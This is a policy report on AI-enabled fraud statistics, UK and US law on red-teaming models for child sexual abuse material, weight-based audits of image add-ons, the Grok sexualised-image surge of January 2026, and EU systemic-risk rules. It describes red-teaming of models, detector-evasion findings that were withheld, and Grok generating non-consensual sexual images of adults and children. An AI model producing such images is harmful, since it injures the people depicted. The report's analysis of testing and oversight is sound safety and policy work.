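Many victims never report a crime, so some organisations estimate the full cost. The Consumer Federation of America put American losses from online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion for 2025 and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation built its estimate on the FBI's data and seems to have scaled up the AI figure by the same factor as the rest. If so, the $6.3 billion relies on the same weak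 definition as the FBI's figure. The gap is even wider in the headline of Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), which gives $15.9 billion for reported scams and more than $500 billion a year for estimated ones.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, publishes the main figures on payment fraud in Britain. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) records losses of £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4%. Of this, £576 million was authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses in the first half of 2026 were 8% higher than a year earlier, at £659.5 million, and that push payment fraud rose 22% to £316 million. A separate national database recorded more than 220,000 fraud cases in the same six months, the most for any first half-year. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases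 Hit Record High*, attributes the rise to identity fraud and criminals taking over people's accounts.

UK Finance divides push payment fraud into eight types of scam, none of which is defined by whether the criminal used AI. The report's claims about AI appear in a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud-detection technology, who write that criminals use AI to "scale and refine attacks". They may well be right, but they do not say how much of the £1.28 billion is due to AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* presents UK Finance's finding that 66% of push payment cases began online as a sign that scammers were using AI. That is weak evidence, because people ran scams online long before chatbots existed.

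UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which for romance and investment scams can be years after the first message. Some of the losses in the 2025 figures therefore came from scams that began before criminals had access to the models that the institute tested.

### From a model's answers to money lost

To predict losses from a model's score, a government would need to know how many offenders use the model, how many people each one reaches, what share of those people pay, and how much each victim loses. Multiplying these four numbers gives the total loss. The government would then have to subtract what the same offenders would have stolen with their existing tools.

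Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 offenders each contact 500 people a year and 1% of those people lose £2,000 each, for a yearly loss of £10 million. A new model then comes out, and some of its answers score high on the institute's test.

| What happens after the release (all figures invented) | Offenders | People each one reaches | Share who pay | Yearly loss | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
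| Offenders already had tools that were just as good | 1,000 | 500 | 1% | £10 million | None |
| Offenders save time and contact more people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | £20 million | £10 million |
| They contact more people, but banks and victims stop more scams | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | £10 million | None |
| Messages become more convincing | 1,000 | 500 | 1.5% | £15 million | £5 million |
| New offenders take up the crime | 1,500 | 500 | 1% | £15 million | £5 million |

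The same test score is compatible with every row of the table. It gives some idea of whether a model could save a criminal time or improve a message, but not of how many criminals will use the model or how well banks will respond.

In the British figures for 2025, scam attempts rose much faster than losses. BioCatch recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine financial institutions. Across UK Finance's members, confirmed cases of push payment fraud rose by 7% and losses from it rose by 19%. Cases of fraud that the account holder did not authorise, such as the use of stolen card details, rose by 11%, but losses fell by 5%, and banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way. If AI mainly increases the number of attempts, much of its effect may never appear in the loss figures.

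The test scores don't match the pattern of losses either. Models helped most with CEO impersonation, yet British losses from that crime fell to £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021. Models helped less with romance scams, where losses reached a record £39.2 million. This may be partly because banks can warn customers when the name on an account doesn't match the intended recipient. Such a warning helps against a criminal posing as someone's boss, but does little for a victim who has chosen to trust the person receiving the money.

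Investment scams cost £221.5 million in Britain in 2025. If AI doubled British losses from CEO impersonation, total losses would rise by less than if investment scam losses grew 3%. An institute that wanted to reduce losses would therefore probably test investment fraud next.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) criticises tests of hacking skills on similar grounds and proposes that evaluators consider how attackers operate and how much damage an attack would do, as well as what a model can do. For fraud, much of that information exists but is scattered. AI companies can see some of the accounts that criminals use, banks know what their customers lost, and police interview offenders. An institute could work with all three to trace a sample of frauds from the model to the payment, which would show more about AI's contribution than a victim's guess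 on a complaint form.

Because its remit included fraud, the institute produced a repeatable way to compare how readily different models assist a fraudster, which neither the FBI nor UK Finance has. A developer could use it to find weak safeguards, and a government could use it to notice if new models became more helpful to criminals. A minister could not use it to work out how much money the public has lost to AI-assisted fraud, or whether the institute's work has prevented any losses.

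### Newer models

The newest models in the test came out in 2025, and none were from Google. Related skills have advanced quickly since then. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. A model that is better at hacking isn't necessarily more willing to help with a romance scam, and strong safeguards could keep a newer model's fraud scores low. But the link between longer reasoning and more helpful answers is a reason to repeat the test.

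The test's format may also need to change, because it measures written answers, whereas an AI agent could send the messages and reply to victims itself. The AI Security Institute was already planning tests of agents in 2025. Researchers elsewhere can repeat the text-based test themselves, since the institute offers the prompts, scoring rules and code to those whose identity it has verified.

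## Why testing models for abuse material needs a change in the law

The UK institute tested language models for fraud by asking for help with invented crimes and scoring the answers. It could not test image generators for child sexual abuse material in the same way, because a model that fails the test produces an illegal image. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law in England and Wales forbids creating such an image as well as keeping or sharing it. In the United States, even a test that produces no image may be a crime. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that trying to generate the material is unlawful there, whatever the tester's purpose.

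Testers can assess other dangerous capabilities without coming close to committing the crime. A language model's answer to a question about growing a pathogen is still far from a weapon, and the UK institute measures hacking skills on simulated networks. But if an image generator produces CSAM during a test, the image itself is illegal. A government can therefore include both CSAM and biological weapons in its framework when the law allows direct testing only for the weapons.

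The ban affects developers as well as public bodies. In a paper on its proposed change to the law, the UK government said that developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed or check whether a fix had worked.

### The British testing power

On 12 November 2025, about two months before the Grok images, the British government proposed letting approved organisations test models for CSAM. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* lists AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that these testers would be able to assess models before release.

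The Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, already contained a power to authorise tests, but only of tools built for making CSAM. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, set out a replacement that would cover AI models more generally and extend to non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography.

Parliament passed this as section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Ministers may now write regulations that give authorised testers a defence to offences including making or possessing indecent images of children and creating fake intimate images of adults. The defence can cover tests of whether somebody built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, and tests of whether a tool can make it at all. A developer would want to know the latter about a general-purpose model.

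The government told the House of Lords that testers would have to meet "rigorous conditions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Section 111 leaves those conditions to the regulations, which may let ministers suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge testers fees, and create an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the rules. The AI Security Institute is helping the Home Office consult on the details, which are meant to stop images from leaking, limit what testers may do, and protect the wellbeing of the staff involved. The Institute expects ministers to authorise only a few organisations.

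Parts of the Act took effect at different times. The table gives the position in August 2026.

| Section | What it does | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed for creating CSAM, with up to five years in prison | Not yet in force |
| 99 | Makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, with up to three years in prison | In force since 29 June 2026 |
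| 111 | Lets ministers create a defence for authorised testers | In force since 29 June 2026, as a power to make regulations |

Bringing section 111 into force did not by itself make any test lawful. Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the government had not yet put the defence into operation, so no tester could rely on it. Mai and Heine work at the UK institute, which is helping to design the scheme, so they are well placed to know its status.

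The IWF welcomed the power in March 2026, but pointed out that it allows testing without requiring it. The IWF wants an AI bill to make developers test their systems before putting them on the market. In a survey it cited, more than four in five of 2,204 British adults wanted regulation to make AI systems safe by design, though support for that general idea does not show what people think of any particular test.

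Section 111 also does not require anyone to act on a bad result. If an authorised tester found that a popular image generator could produce CSAM, the developer would have strong reputational reasons to fix it, but no duty under section 111 to do so. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says that the new offence in section 72 targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

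### The protocol for developers and hosting sites

The UK AI Security Institute and Thorn published their safety protocol in December 2025, while the bill was still before Parliament. The institute presents it as a guide to what companies should do with test results and how to manage risks that formal tests do not cover. It is for developers of AI models and tools, and for the websites and other intermediaries that make models available.

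The protocol asks companies to design models that users cannot easily prompt to produce CSAM or adapt for that purpose. Once a model is available, the sites that host it and the companies that deploy it should control who has access, look for misuse, and have a process for responding to it.

The protocol lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data and model outputs as an unsolved problem. A company that cannot reliably detect the material will struggle to keep it out of a model or to notice when a user has generated it. The AI Security Institute accepts that pre-release checks cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Its mapping of how offenders work is meant to identify other points where companies or police could intervene.

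### The case for an American safe harbour

American federal law has no safe harbour for people who test models for CSAM, and its treatment of synthetic images makes the legal risk hard to judge. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which prohibits obscene synthetic depictions. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether a work has serious artistic or other value. Mai and colleagues point out that a court has to judge this from the context, not from the image alone. A tester therefore cannot be sure beforehand which outputs would be legal.

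Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to protect people who test AI models for abuse material. She argues that because tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, the law should encourage the companies to make their models as safe as possible (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Red teams have to work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders can experiment freely.

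Thorn's experience supports this. Its engineers build software that detects abuse material, but they cannot keep any of the material. When a program performs badly, they have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to handle the material. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it were clearer which parts of the work were legally risky. Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, promised in 2024 to follow safety principles from Thorn that include red teaming for CSAM, but few describe publicly how they do it. Anthropic said its own experts carry out such tests but gave no details.

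Pfefferkorn favours a short federal law that protects only this kind of testing. Other solutions would be quicker but less secure. The Department of Justice could publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for security researchers who break into computers in good faith, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn thinks this would not work on a large scale.

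State law cannot solve the problem. Mithani reports that Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but Mai and colleagues record no testing exemption in any state. Even if Arkansas would not prosecute a tester, federal prosecutors could still do so under the stricter federal law. The benchmarks proposed in the SAFE AI Act would face the same obstacle.

One objection to a safe harbour is that offenders might pose as safety researchers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would exclude most impostors, but also independent academics, whose findings the public might trust more than a company's own. Under the British plan, ministers approve each organisation. They could include outsiders after checking them, but the number of tests would then depend on how many applicants officials could vet.

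Pfefferkorn has also found that some people in Congress object to protecting red teams because they think it would help large technology companies that deserve punishment. A carefully written law could protect testing and still leave a company liable for what its released product does. It would be harder to remove the risk that testing creates new abuse images, some of which could resemble real children and might leak. Congress would need rules on storing and destroying these images, as British ministers do.

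Developers in Germany face a related dilemma. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, analysed German law with the help of two public prosecutors. They found that developers, researchers and company heads could in some circumstances be liable for assisting a user who generates CSAM, and that the quality of their content moderation could affect the outcome. Developers have a legal reason to make sure their filters work, but German law also penalises generating the images that a direct test would produce.

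### Harmless stand-ins and checks on training data

Researchers who cannot generate CSAM can ask a model for a harmless picture that requires a similar ability. This is useful because image generators can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model trained on data without abuse images may still be able to make them.

Some researchers have studied whether a developer could prevent this by also removing ordinary pictures of children from the training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in an early test her team automatically filtered out about 94% of these pictures, but the model could still draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute for the prohibited content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports that even the best of many automatic filters did not make misuse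 difficult, and concludes that for now only companies able to afford very expensive manual filtering could expect to do better.

A substitute like this can show that a defence is too weak, because a model that easily makes the harmless combination has kept the relevant ability. But a model might fail to draw the glasses for reasons unrelated to how it would respond to an offender, so its failure does not show that the defence is strong enough.

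Other methods look for evidence that a finished model learned from abuse images. In a membership inference test, an investigator estimates whether a particular image was in the training data. Mai and colleagues say these tests are not yet reliable enough for court, where false accusations would have to be very rare, though they work better on small modifications trained on only a few images. The investigator also has to know which image to look for.

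Investigators can instead try to make a model reproduce its training images, but models rarely store whole images. In research cited by Mai and colleagues, an attempt with 350,000 images that appeared especially often in the training data recovered only 109 near copies. *Position* (2026), a paper on open problems in AI and child safety, adds that current techniques would require prompting a model for CSAM, which breaks American law. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the training data was clean, and even weaker evidence that the model is safe.

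### Auditing a model without generating images

People often adapt open-weight image generators with small add-on files, which change what a model produces without replacing the model. Most research on these files concerns harmless uses, such as imitating a drawing style, but offenders make and trade add-ons that specialise a model in CSAM. A hosting site that wants to block these add-ons cannot lawfully test them.

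Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a way to examine an add-on without producing an image. The image generators they studied turn random noise into an image over many steps. The researchers attached each add-on to its model, supplied random noise with no written request, and recorded the activity inside the model. They averaged these recordings and never converted the result into an image. They then trained a statistical program to use the averages to distinguish between harmless add-ons, add-ons for adult pornography and add-ons specialised for CSAM.

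The researchers tested the method on three image generators, using about 1,000 harmless and pornographic add-ons from a public website. Authorised organisations kept control of the CSAM add-ons, and the researchers handled no abuse images. The program identified every CSAM add-on, but the samples were small, so the last column of the table gives the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with that result, by the usual 95% standard.

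| Image generator | CSAM add-ons tested | Missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 0 | about 15% |
| Second | 34 | 0 | about 8% |
| Third | 74 | 0 | about 4% |

The program also wrongly flagged up to about 4% of other add-ons, depending on the model. Suppose a site receives 100,000 new add-ons, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM. A program that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 1,099 files, or about 11 for every real case. At 4%, it would flag 4,096, or about 41 for every real case. Staff could not check doubtful files by generating images, so they would need other evidence or help from an authorised body. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that a few of the pornographic add-ons counted as mistakes had in fact learned from CSAM.

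The method detects whether somebody trained an add-on directly on abuse material, but not whether a new general-purpose model could produce such material, which an AI safety institute would most want to know before release. It may also miss abilities that appear only when a user combines several files. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave both problems to later research.

In July 2026 the UK institute published a cheaper method that does not run the model at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examine only the numbers in the add-on file. In the simplest case, an add-on changes part of a model by an amount

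ΔW = γwaᵀ

Here *a* is the input cue that activates the add-on, *w* is the direction in which the add-on pushes the model's output, and γ is the strength of the push. Africa and colleagues extract *w* because it reflects what the add-on's maker wanted the model to produce. Real add-ons are more complicated, so the researchers take the strongest such direction in each of several layers of the model and give these directions to a simple classifier.

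Africa and colleagues could not lawfully study the real target, so they trained hundreds of harmless add-ons, including 300 on synthetic faces of adults, youths and children. Their classifier separated the three age groups with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the method based on random noise scored 0.967. When they applied the classifier to 627 add-ons that had nothing to do with age, it did not confidently assign any of them to an age group.

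These results show that the numbers in a file can reveal its subject, but they do not show that the method would recognise an add-on for CSAM, because none of the test files involved sexual content. Africa and colleagues also found two ways of evading detection that worked moderately well, and withheld the details. Suriyakumar and colleagues have stronger evidence about CSAM itself, despite their small samples, because they tested add-ons for CSAM. The institute could run a similar comparison if ministers authorised it to hold such files.

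### Output filters and altered models

A company that runs its own image service can check each request and each finished picture. Hashes can only identify known images, so companies also use classifiers, programs that estimate whether a picture contains prohibited content. Africa and colleagues note that these classifiers are hard to validate because developers rarely disclose the benchmarks they use.

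Even a published score would show only the share of test pictures that the classifier judged correctly, not how often the model makes abuse images or how often a persistent user gets one past the filter. A direct test measures the whole service. In research cited by Mai and colleagues, testers asked 155 face-swapping services to produce nude images, and 70% did so. An authorised British tester could in principle get an equally clear result for CSAM.

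Neither result would be much evidence about an open-weight model after its release. The filters are usually separate from the model, and people who run their own copies can leave them out. They can also adapt the model, so even a direct test before release would cover a version that offenders may no longer use. The IWF wants developers to show before release that a system cannot be adapted to generate CSAM, but no finite set of tests could prove this for a model that anyone can alter. Testers could still compare how much effort it takes to adapt different models, and developers could use the results to make adaptation harder.

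Hosting sites can screen altered models as people upload them, but they cannot rely on the descriptions that come with the files. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 add-ons from one large site and found that only 21% contained detailed records of their training. British law gives the sites little reason to look more closely. Under section 72, a site that unknowingly stores a prohibited tool for a user commits no offence if it removes the tool promptly after finding out, and the section does not oblige it to search.

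Files that offenders exchange privately never pass through a hosting site, but police may find them on a seized computer. The same audits could then help show that somebody made or adapted a tool for abuse, which prosecutors will have to prove once section 72 is in force. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under laws of this kind in England and Wales or the United States, so no court has yet decided how much weight to give such evidence.

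## The Grok images of January 2026

In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved testers check AI models for child sexual abuse material. Before Parliament had passed this into law, the widely used chatbot Grok was publicly producing sexualised images of real people, including children. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and also owned the social platform X.

### From launch to restrictions

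xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Grok has its own account on X. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, contrast this with standalone deepfake apps, which do not put the result in front of the victim and millions of others.

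Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, according to the *New York Times* analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked it to undress women and children.

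According to Lau and colleagues, X's leadership at first dismissed the reports as "legacy media lies", and Musk responded to evidence with laughing emojis. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, though Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives the date as 9 January. The same article reports that on 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying users.

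These limits worked on X but not elsewhere. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Grok's separate app and website could still produce far more explicit pictures. X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children that researchers had identified were still public.

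xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. In a statement quoted by Rankin, the company blamed "bad actors" for the misuse and said that it had quickly strengthened its safeguards in response. In fact, eight days passed between Musk's post and the first restriction.

### How many images Grok made

The estimates come from three groups, which examined different samples and counted different things. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report, covered the days around the start of the surge. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that studies online hate, used AI to help classify a random sample. Its counts appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized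 images*.

| Source | Dates of the images examined | Number examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 | People who looked 18 or younger | 2% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
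| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 | Sexualised images of likely children | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The two totals for sexualised images are compatible, since the *Times* counted only women and was deliberately conservative. Both imply a higher hourly rate than an earlier estimate of 6,700 images an hour, which Lau and colleagues describe as the peak. A total of 1.8 million over nine days averages about 8,300 an hour, so the earlier estimate was either too low or based on a narrower definition.

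The figure for children is not precise to all five digits, because CCDH scaled it up from 101 such images in its sample. With a random sample of that size, chance variation alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age from a picture could widen that range.

CCDH also counted a picture as sexualised if the person wore underwear or swimwear, so some of the 23,338 images might not meet a legal definition of CSAM. Because the estimate is a midpoint and CCDH's category is broader than the crime, it does not support the claim in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. The estimate is also not comparable with the 6,310 AI images that IWF confirmed as illegal in the first half of 2026, because IWF's analysts assess each picture against the law.

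CCDH also did not check whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some of the three million adult images were presumably jokes that users made about themselves, as Musk's was. Even if only a tenth were non-consensual, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days. By comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

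### Who acted, and under what power

According to Lau and colleagues, Indonesia and Malaysia went furthest by temporarily blocking Grok. India's technology ministry demanded an audit and threatened to remove X's safe harbour, which protects a platform from legal liability for what its users post. Regulators in Europe and two American states began slower proceedings that could end in penalties.

| Authority | Law | Opened | Most it could lead to | Latest position |
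|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | 12 January 2026 | A fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; a court order cutting off the service | Open, with no provisional finding by 14 October |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January 2026 | A fine of 6% of worldwide turnover | Undecided on 3 December |
| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer-protection laws | 23 November 2026 | In Virginia, $2,500 for each wilful violation, surrender of profits and a court order | Newly filed |

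Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, a week before opening its case. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, protected users from it and removed it quickly. In February it announced that its researchers would carry out a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes CSAM and intimate image abuse. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography meant for adults, and X fixed the fault at once (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). That fault was not directly related to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation.

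The Online Safety Act also left a large gap. It covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Its duties on illegal content usually don't apply to images that a chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the internet. In February, Ofcom (2026) therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, where AI Forensics had found the most explicit material. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, opened a separate investigation the same day. It covers how xAI both developed and deployed Grok, and whether the company built in safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data.

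The European Commission's case concerns X's duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Digital Services Act's term for risks that a very large platform poses to society. The AI Act uses the same phrase for risks from the most capable AI models. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

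*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the EU's €120 million fine on X in late 2025 followed a two-year investigation into breaches unrelated to these images, including the design of X's blue checkmarks. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government. If the Grok case also took two years, the Commission would decide it in early 2028.

The American lawsuits depend largely on what the companies told the public. Virginia argues that Musk's companies misled consumers by claiming safeguards they had not put in place. It also alleges that xAI left out protections that most large developers use, so that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Virginia says that limiting the tool to paying users simply made the abuse profitable. The states still have to prove these allegations. Federal regulators had taken no official action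 by early February. The Senate, however, had unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to strengthen protections for victims of sexual deepfakes, and sent it to the House.

### The institutes and the frontier-safety rules

None of the actions described so far came from an AI safety institute, and the institutes could not have ordered X to change anything. The UK institute published its voluntary protocol with Thorn in the same month that xAI opened the image tools to everyone.

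No institute is known to have tested Grok's image feature before its release. The main tests that the UK and US institutes have published cover other subjects, but the UK institute keeps much of its work private and could have examined Grok without saying so.

The law would have stopped a tester from asking Grok for CSAM. Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) reports that Riana Pfefferkorn cited the Grok case in January when she again called for an American safe harbour. But most of Grok's sexualised images showed adults, and a tester could have used a photograph of a consenting adult. That test would have exposed the main fault within minutes, although it would have shown less about how well Grok protected children. Legal risk therefore does not explain why xAI released a feature that undressed adults.

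xAI's own safety framework, dated the day of Musk's post, covers "abuse potential", a phrase broad enough to include sexual images of real people. Yet a company can evaluate abuse potential by asking a chatbot about weapons and never check its image editor. Vergnolle cites reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, the company had little capacity to test a new image tool, whatever its framework covered.

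California's law on frontier models took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the surge began. It requires developers to report only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it did not require a report on Grok's images. The EU's AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its definition of these includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Sexual images of real people might qualify, but the duty would apply only if the model behind Grok's image feature were one of those models.

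By contrast, the Grok images fit easily into a framework that counts any harm from AI. *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor, classifies the case as an AI incident because the harm had already occurred. The entry has no legal effect.

### Whether existing regulators were enough

One argument for leaving this harm to existing regulators is that Ofcom, the Commission and the states began proceedings under laws they already had. X also restricted the feature within three or four days of Ofcom's first contact, and within about ten days the share of sexualised images on the platform had fallen sharply.

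It is hard to know how much of that improvement regulators caused. X also faced public outrage and press coverage, and it made the changes before either Ofcom or the Commission had ruled. The threat of a large fine may well have helped, in which case the regulators contributed mainly through powers they had not yet used.

Speed is the greater weakness. On the *Times*'s figures, Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during the surge, and Ofcom's investigation was still open nine months later. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, concedes in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that the process for blocking a service is not "particularly speedy", because a court has to approve each order. Even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests a new power to require a company to take temporary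 action in urgent cases. That would shorten the next episode on a platform, but it would not cover images that a standalone chatbot makes in private unless Parliament also changed the Act's scope.

### What testing before release could have changed

Lau and colleagues report that many experts saw a different gap: because Grok was part of a social platform, it came under laws that deal with harmful content after it appears, rather than rules that require an AI product to be safe before release. In Britain, for example, the Online Safety Act required X to assess the risks of its service but did not give an outside body the chance to test Grok's image editor before the public could use it.

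It fits the European case less well. The Digital Services Act already requires a very large platform to assess a new function before deployment if it is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it, and doubts that adding new rules is better than enforcing these. (The EU has since added one anyway, a ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in December 2026.)

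However, X wrote those reports about itself and chose what to include. An independent test of the image editor would have given the Commission evidence that did not depend on X's candour. An AI safety institute could have run such a test, and so could a technically competent regulator, as Ofcom's audit after the release suggests.

A test would have made the most difference if xAI did not know what its product would do. After 31 December the company almost certainly knew, because the results were appearing on its own platform, yet it left the feature open to everyone for another week. Virginia alleges that the permissive design was deliberate from the start, noting that xAI marketed a "spicy mode". If that is true, xAI would have learned little from a private test report. Changing the product would have required someone with the power to delay the release, or a customer important enough to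 insist on changes. The US government could have been such a customer, but in January 2026 the Defense Secretary announced that the Pentagon would deploy Grok across its classified and unclassified systems.

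## The European Union's list of systemic risks

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model or restrict the model's sale. The British and American institutes lack these powers. The Act's strictest duties for model developers concern "systemic risks", a term that clearly covers help with biological weapons but may not cover CSAM. In 2026 EU legislators separately banned AI systems that make CSAM.

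### What makes a risk systemic

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the Act's three-part definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

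CSAM violates children's fundamental rights, and a weakness in a popular model could affect every app that uses it. But the EU's definition of systemic risk also requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and offenders already make CSAM with far less advanced image generators.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The image generators that offenders run on their own computers take far less computation to train, so their developers normally do not have these duties.

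### The four risks every signatory must assess

In July 2025 the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, wrote the chapter on safety and security. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but those that do not sign must still comply with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

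The chapter's appendix, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

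For each risk, a signatory describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators usually have to test the model as well. If the risk is too high, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Fraud is not on the list, but some of it could count as the listed risk of harmful manipulation, which includes deception and personalised targeting, particularly over a long conversation. An automated romance scam aimed at millions of people might qualify, but a criminal's use of a chatbot to deceive one victim would not. Child sexual abuse material does not resemble any of the four listed risks.

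### Whether CSAM can enter by the Code's procedure

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, using a procedure with three steps.

| Step | What the signatory does | What happens to CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| Compile a list | Lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic | It goes on the list for a model that can make images |
| Analyse each risk | Checks three "essential" characteristics and considers six "contributing" ones | It plausibly has two of the essential characteristics, but the third is doubtful |
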